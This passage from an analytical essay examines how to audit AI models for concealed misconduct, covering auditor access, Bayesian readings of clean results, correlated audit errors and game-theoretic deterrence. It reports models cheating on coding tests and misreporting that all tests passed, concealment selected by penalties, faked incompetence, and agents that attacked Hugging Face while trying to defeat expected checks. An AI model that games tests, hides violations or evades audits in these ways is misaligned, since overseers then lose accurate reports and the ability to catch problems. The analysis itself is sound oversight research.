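However, their experiments suggest that more access isn't always the best thing to ask for. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how many of the audited model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. They then looked for combinations that produced equally good audits, which would let an auditor accept less of one resource in exchange for more of another.

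The results depended on the task:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computation helped more than access to internals.
- To detect whether a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different input, access to internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most.
- To detect lies by language models, the first step into the hidden layers brought most of the benefit. For kinds of lie the auditor hadn't trained on, seeing more layers didn't always help, but a larger auditing network did.

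The second task is the most relevant to anti-forensics, since it involves a developer falsifying the evidence. But the models audited in the first two tasks were small classifiers, and only the lie detection task used large language models. The figures are also lower bounds, because a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The comparison didn't include logs, checkpoints or training records, which may matter more than an extra layer of activations to an auditor tracing where a behaviour came from.

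Developers have reason to limit access because activations and training data can reveal trade secrets or personal information, and outsiders can use even ordinary query access to copy some of a model's abilities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, so the company gives selected evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. In October 2026, the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

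Evaluators who work inside a company can watch a model during training instead of asking for records afterwards, so they can check whether the company is keeping the right evidence while there is still time to save it. But they may also become dependent on the company. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment from OpenAI apart from the free credits. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that wanting developers to remain willing to invite outsiders affected some of their judgement calls while editing the report.

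Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have extensive access with a larger number of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. The embedded evaluators could make sure that the company preserves hashes, checkpoints and logs, which the outside auditors could later check. No rule yet requires this. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what information embedded evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund their work.

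## What a clean audit result shows

An auditor with complete records and full access to a model may still find nothing wrong. This result is more reassuring the more likely the audit was to detect a problem the model was concealing. Forensic examiners face the same problem when a court asks whether someone could have tampered with a disk that looks normal.

### How examiners reason when they find no signs of tampering

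In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider and colleagues write that examiners usually argue tampering is improbable if they see no clear signs of it, it would have taken a lot of effort, and no possible culprit has an evident motive or evident competence.

Suppose the browser history on a work laptop shows that an employee visited a competitor's website on a Sunday. The examiner finds no contradictions, and a convincing forgery would have required editing several databases and logs. If the only other person with access was a receptionist with no technical training and no quarrel with the employee, tampering is unlikely. If it was a system administrator who wanted the employee's job, the examiner should be less confident, even though the evidence on the laptop is the same.

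Each of these premises is harder to establish for a capable model. The absence of signs means little unless the auditor looked in the right places. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because the readings might have been partial. Of those readings, 74 had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the company's software would read. A hash can prove that nobody altered such a record, but the record still covers only the first part of the data. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it sampled and what it left out. A clean audit result needs the same information, including which inputs and layers the auditor examined.

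Students forging a memory image needed more than 15 hours on average. The premise that forging evidence takes a lot of effort is weaker for AI models, because training can repeat an adjustment millions of times without anyone getting tired.

A motive doesn't require the model to want anything. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats a penalty for detected cheating as a form of selection. In its mathematical model, the penalty can restore honest effort on tasks that an AI system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if concealment reduces the net reward by less than the penalty would and concealed cheating still yields a higher net reward than honest work. Auditors can therefore look for the equivalent of a motive in the training records, such as a penalty for detected cheating on tasks that the model could rarely solve.

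Asking the model about its motives is less useful. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven models what they would do in work dilemmas that offered an improper shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut all 200 times. Ozer and Nti then gave models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. Its earlier answers did not predict its behavior in the coding tasks, though the dilemmas and the tasks were too different for the contrast to prove those answers insincere.

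Rein observes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, which is somewhat reassuring. But incompetence is easier to fake than competence. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its economic theory of AI agents on this asymmetry, with agents that can conceal a capability but can't fake one. A model that succeeds at hiding information in a test has the skill, but a model that fails may either lack the skill or be holding back.

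### The chance of concealment after a clean result

Bayes' rule combines these considerations. If *C* means that a model is concealing something, the chance of concealment after a clean result is

P(*C* | clean) = P(clean | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(clean | *C*) P(*C*) + P(clean | not *C*) P(not *C*)].

P(*C*) is the probability, before the audit, that a model is concealing something. It depends mainly on motive and competence. P(clean | *C*) is the audit's miss rate, the share of concealing models that pass. P(clean | not *C*) is the share of honest models that pass.

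For example, suppose that 5% of models conceal something and that honest models pass 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are concealing something and 9,500 are honest, and 9,025 of the honest ones pass. If the audit misses 10% of the concealing models, 50 of them also pass. The chance that a model with a clean result is concealing something is then 50 / 9,075, or 0.55%. The table gives this chance for other assumptions:

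| Audit | Concealing models that pass | Honest models that pass | Chance of concealment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One, misses 10% | 50 | 9,025 | 0.55% |
| One, misses 70% | 350 | 9,025 | 3.7% |
| Two, each misses 70%, independent errors | 245 | 8,574 | 2.8% |
| Two, each misses 70%, fully shared errors | 350 | 9,025 | 3.7% |

An audit that misses 70% of concealing models is only slightly better than no audit. It would take eight such audits with independent errors to match a single audit that misses 10%, and about a third of honest models would fail at least one of them.

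All the inputs in this example are assumptions. Nobody knows what share of models conceal something, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a developer's records show that a flawed reward favoured concealment, an auditor might start from 50% instead of 5%. A clean result from the audit that misses 70% would then leave a 42% chance of concealment.

### Why measured miss rates may not hold

A miss rate of 70% isn't unusually pessimistic. The agent in *AuditBench* missed about half of the planted behaviours in the easiest group of models and 78% in the hardest. But a miss rate measured on one set of models may not apply to another, or even to the same models with a different auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that results varied widely depending on which automated auditor was paired with which target model. For example, auditors based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 gave very different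 estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests.

Small test sets are another problem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests an audit method on five models with hidden behaviours and five controls. One hidden behaviour was to stop warning users about obvious dangers when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. A method that found all five hidden behaviours could still have a true miss rate as high as 45%, because a method with that miss rate would find all five about one time in twenty. The paper acknowledges that its initial set-up is not fully comparable to an audit of a leading model before release.

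The most serious problem is that researchers mostly measure miss rates on models that aren't resisting the audit. Suppose an audit misses 10% of concealing models that don't resist it and 90% of those that do. If a fifth of the 500 concealing models resist, then 40 of the 400 unresisting models pass, along with 90 of the 100 resisting ones. Of the 9,155 models that pass, 130 are concealing, so the chance of concealment after a clean result is 1.4%. An auditor who had tested the method only on unresisting models would estimate 0.55%. More than two thirds of the concealing models that pass are resisting ones, which later audits of the same type would probably miss too.

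### Shared errors

The table shows that a second audit adds nothing if it misses exactly the same models as the first. Most pairs of audits fall between full independence and full dependence. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this with a correlation *ρ*. If each of two audits misses a share *p* of concealing models, both miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The chance that both audits miss a concealing model rises from *p*² when *ρ* = 0 to *p* when *ρ* = 1. With *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.5, both audits miss 59.5% of concealing models. If the audits' false alarms have the same correlation, the chance of concealment after two clean results is 3.3%.

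Adding more audits of the same kind quickly stops helping. A group of *n* audits, each pair with correlation *ρ*, is worth only

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, no number of audits is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of AI models used as judges, in which nine judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes.

Reliability engineers estimate what share of failures have a common cause, and the same method can be applied to audits. Suppose two audits rely on the same probe, and the probe fails on half of all concealing models. Each audit also independently misses 40% of the rest, so each misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%, of concealing models. The share that both audits miss is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4², or 58%. More audits with the same probe can bring that share closer to 50% but never below it.

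Using different components doesn't guarantee independence either. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Similarly, a probe and a natural language autoencoder might both miss a concept that humans have no word for.

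Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this matters when developers rely on several layers of safety. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many failure modes. They also argue that a less reliable technique can be more valuable if it fails in different situations. Their analysis doesn't cover audits, but the same arithmetic applies. An auditor who already has one audit that misses 70% would gain more from an independent one that misses 85% than from another that misses the same 70%.

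Using AI investigators makes shared errors more likely. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) uses the July investigators' doubts about their AI readers as its main example. The investigators had little choice but to use AI readers, because the message board alone contained about 1.2 million file fragments. Humans could still have checked a random sample of the material the AI readers classified as unimportant, to get a rough estimate of what those readers missed.

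### Signs of concealment without the hidden content

An audit can produce useful evidence without revealing what a model is hiding. Forensic examiners often work this way. In their review of anti-forensics research, Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Zax and Adelstein of the traces that popular steganography programs leave after they are uninstalled. An examiner who finds these traces knows that someone had a tool for hiding messages, even if no message turns up.

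In the example above, the audit that misses 10% of concealing models flags 450 of them and 475 honest ones, so a flagged model has a 49% chance of concealing something. For the audit that misses 70%, the chance is 24%. Both chances are far above the initial 5% and high enough to justify delaying a release and investigating further, but not high enough to conclude that the model is concealing something.

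A sign's usefulness depends as much on how often it appears in honest models as in concealing ones. The weaker audit flags 30% of concealing models and 5% of honest ones. If it flagged only 0.5% of honest ones, a flagged model would have a 76% chance of concealing something. Auditors can therefore make a sign more useful by studying ordinary models to learn which oddities are normal.

Odd traces often have innocent causes, as the student who mistook an unaltered disk for a forgery found out. In a neural network, ordinary training probably causes most of the strange patterns an auditor will see. A developer that treated every strange pattern as a sign of concealment would soon stop taking such warnings seriously.

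In the coding experiment, a difference between a model's reasoning and its report was a good sign of concealment. Five models cheated in a total of 467 attempts. In their written reasoning, they recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of these attempts, but they clearly explained it to the user in only 30% of their reports. In many of the other reports, they truthfully stated that all the tests had passed. An auditor who compared the reasoning with the report could see that the model had left out something important, without first having to work out what it had done to the code.

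However, silence and cheating don't always go together. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of its 120 attempts but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time and never explained the conflict.

Hochberg also proposes the comparison described earlier, between a detector used in training and one kept out of it, and states that it relies on assumptions about how the two are calibrated. He reanalysed 266 published training runs and found that scoring the models' outputs with internal representations that training had not changed revealed some problems that probes on the trained models had missed. Other problems could be found only by testing behaviour.

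### Whether random audits can deter concealment

The examples so far have treated the share of concealing models as fixed. But if models respond to the prospect of an audit, the audit affects both how many of them misbehave and how well they hide it. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this with a mathematical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*

They assume that an AI agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into hiding a violation. The developer commits in advance to random audits and sets the size of the sanctions. The agent understands the scoring rules and knows the true probability of an audit.

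Suppose a violation is worth *g* to the agent, concealing it costs *k*, and the evidence survives concealment with probability *s*. If the developer audits a share *a* of cases and imposes a sanction *F* when it finds a violation, the agent has no reason to commit a violation as long as

*a* ≥ (*g* − *k*) / (*sF*)

for every available way of concealing it. The developer can therefore audit rarely if it makes *F* large enough. Economists have long made this argument about crime, but people have limited wealth to lose, whereas a developer can choose the size of the penalty in an AI agent's training objective.

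Suppose *g* = 10, *F* = 100, and the authorised action is worth 0. The agent can conceal evidence, which lowers its utility by 4 and reduces the chance that the evidence survives to 10%.

| Share audited | Value of an open violation | Value of a concealed violation | Agent's best choice | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 5.8 | Open violation | 2% |
| 10% | 0 | 5 | Concealed violation | 1% |
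| 70% | −60 | −1 | Authorised action | No violation to detect |

The developer audits five times as often in the second row as in the first but catches half as many violations. This illustrates one of Gans and Holden's main results, that stronger auditing deters some misconduct but causes the remaining violations to be better hidden. They show that as auditing increases, an agent that still commits violations can become less likely to be caught and can do more harm to others.

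Announcing stricter audits can also make a clean result less reassuring, even if fewer models conceal anything. Suppose the announcement reduces the share of concealing models from 5% to 2%, but the remaining ones hide better, so the audit misses 70% of them instead of 10%. The chance that a model with a clean result is concealing something then rises from 0.55% to 1.5%.

Rare audits can still deter every type of agent in Gans and Holden's model if three conditions hold:

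- Evidence of a violation survives concealment.
- The agent can't learn in advance whether there will be an audit.
- The developer can impose sanctions larger than the loss of the reward for the task.

In the example, raising *F* to 10,000 would let the developer deter violations by auditing just 1% of cases. But suppose the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 8 of the 10 it gains from a violation. A violation would then be worth 2, however often the developer audited and however large the sanction was. The developer would have to make the agent give up more than 10 to erase the evidence, or make violations relatively less attractive, for example by giving the agent a credit of 3 for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task.

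If the agent could give up 1 to find out in advance whether a case would be audited, it could limit its violations to unaudited cases. With audits in 1% of cases, this would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 1, or 8.9. The size of the sanction makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. Only auditing at least 90% of cases would remove the advantage. Rare audits with severe sanctions are therefore most vulnerable to an agent that can learn about them in advance.

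Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by an OpenAI model. The agents gained nothing by stopping, and the worst sanction they expected was disqualification, so an unauthorised attempt could never leave them worse off. Evidence of the main violation survived, but the sanction was too small. OpenAI had also fixed the grading method in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning about it.

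Larger penalties can discourage genuine compliance when audits make mistakes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses an evolutionary model in which AI systems can comply, merely appear to comply, or evade evaluation. A larger penalty makes open misconduct less successful, but it also falls on compliant systems that evaluators misclassify. Systems that only appear to comply avoid it. Above a certain level, the penalty therefore favours appearance over compliance, and in some cases no level of penalty favours genuine compliance.

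The alternatives Hochberg examined avoid part of this problem. In his model, withdrawing the reward for cheating doesn't always select for concealment, and neither does rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible. Ozer and Nti's experiment provides some practical support. When they told models to follow the specification if it conflicted with a test, and said they could report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts. But this change also made the instructions clearer, so the result doesn't show that permission to report prevented the cheating.

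### Earlier games between attackers and examiners

Forensic researchers had already used game theory, mostly to help examiners respond to anti-forensics. Their models generally start from an attack or forgery, whereas Gans and Holden ask when an agent would commit a violation at all.

*Game-Theoretic Decision Support for Cyber Forensic Investigations* (Nisioti, Loukas and colleagues, 2021) describes an investigator who examines a company's network after a break-in is over. The investigator doesn't know whether the attacker used anti-forensics, and chooses what to inspect at each step by weighing the value of the evidence against the effort of looking for it. The paper uses incident reports to estimate how likely an attacker is to use anti-forensics, though these reports leave out attackers whom nobody noticed. AI auditors have no comparable record of how often AI models conceal things.

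Nisioti and colleagues also summarise two earlier approaches. Stamm and colleagues treated the forgery of images and video as a zero-sum game, in which the forger's gain is the investigator's loss. Hasanabadi and colleagues simulated attackers with rootkits against defenders with tools to detect them. Each side repeatedly chose its best response to how often the other had made each move so far. *Game-theoretic defensive approaches for forensic investigators against anti-forensics* uses similar simulations to look for stable strategies for both sides.

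These models could help an auditor with a limited budget choose between a probe, a behavioural test and a search of the training data. To use them, the auditor would need estimates of how well each method works against each kind of concealment, which auditors mostly don't have yet.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* is closer to Gans and Holden's work because it is also about influencing the AI system's choices. In its model, the system can't tell whether a task is real or a test. This uncertainty can lead a misaligned system to reveal its misalignment during a test or to behave well during a real task. Both effects depend on hiding the difference, which is becoming harder as AI systems get better at recognising tests.

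### Whether deterrence applies to a model

Deterrence works on people because they expect a punishment and want to avoid it. A language model may not do either. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction may not change how an AI agent ranks its options. They also point out that concealment may use none of the agent's own resources if it runs on the developer's computers. A threat in a prompt is therefore equivalent to the *F* in their formula only if it changes what the model does.

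Penalties in training don't have this problem, because they can change a model's behaviour without the model expecting anything. But this is selection, as Hochberg describes it, and it can favour whatever avoids detection. Deterrence in the ordinary sense requires a trained model to consider a possible audit when deciding what to do.

Ozer and Nti tested this by telling each model, in half of its attempts, that a human auditor would review every change it made to a file. Across the five models in their main experiment, the odds of cheating fell by about 40%, but this was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. The effect varied greatly between models:

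| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The two Claude models in the experiment never cheated, with or without the notice. Ozer and Nti did not plan the comparisons between individual models in advance, and they added Kimi and Gemini later, so these results are exploratory. Still, the drops for Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol are unlikely to be due to chance. They also seem to reflect less cheating and not just better concealment, because the researchers checked the final code rather than relying on the models' reports. The notice may have worked more as a reminder of the rules than as a threat.

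Many of the July agents instead looked for ways to defeat the check they expected. They had little to gain from stopping, whereas some models in the coding experiment evidently had an acceptable alternative to cheating. So the prospect of an audit can affect what some models do, but auditors can't assume that it makes them behave better. Before relying on deterrence, a developer could announce audits for a random half of its test runs, then compare the two halves on both the true rate of misconduct and the rate its usual monitors detect. If only the detected rate was lower in the runs with announced audits, the announcement would have led the models to hide their misconduct.
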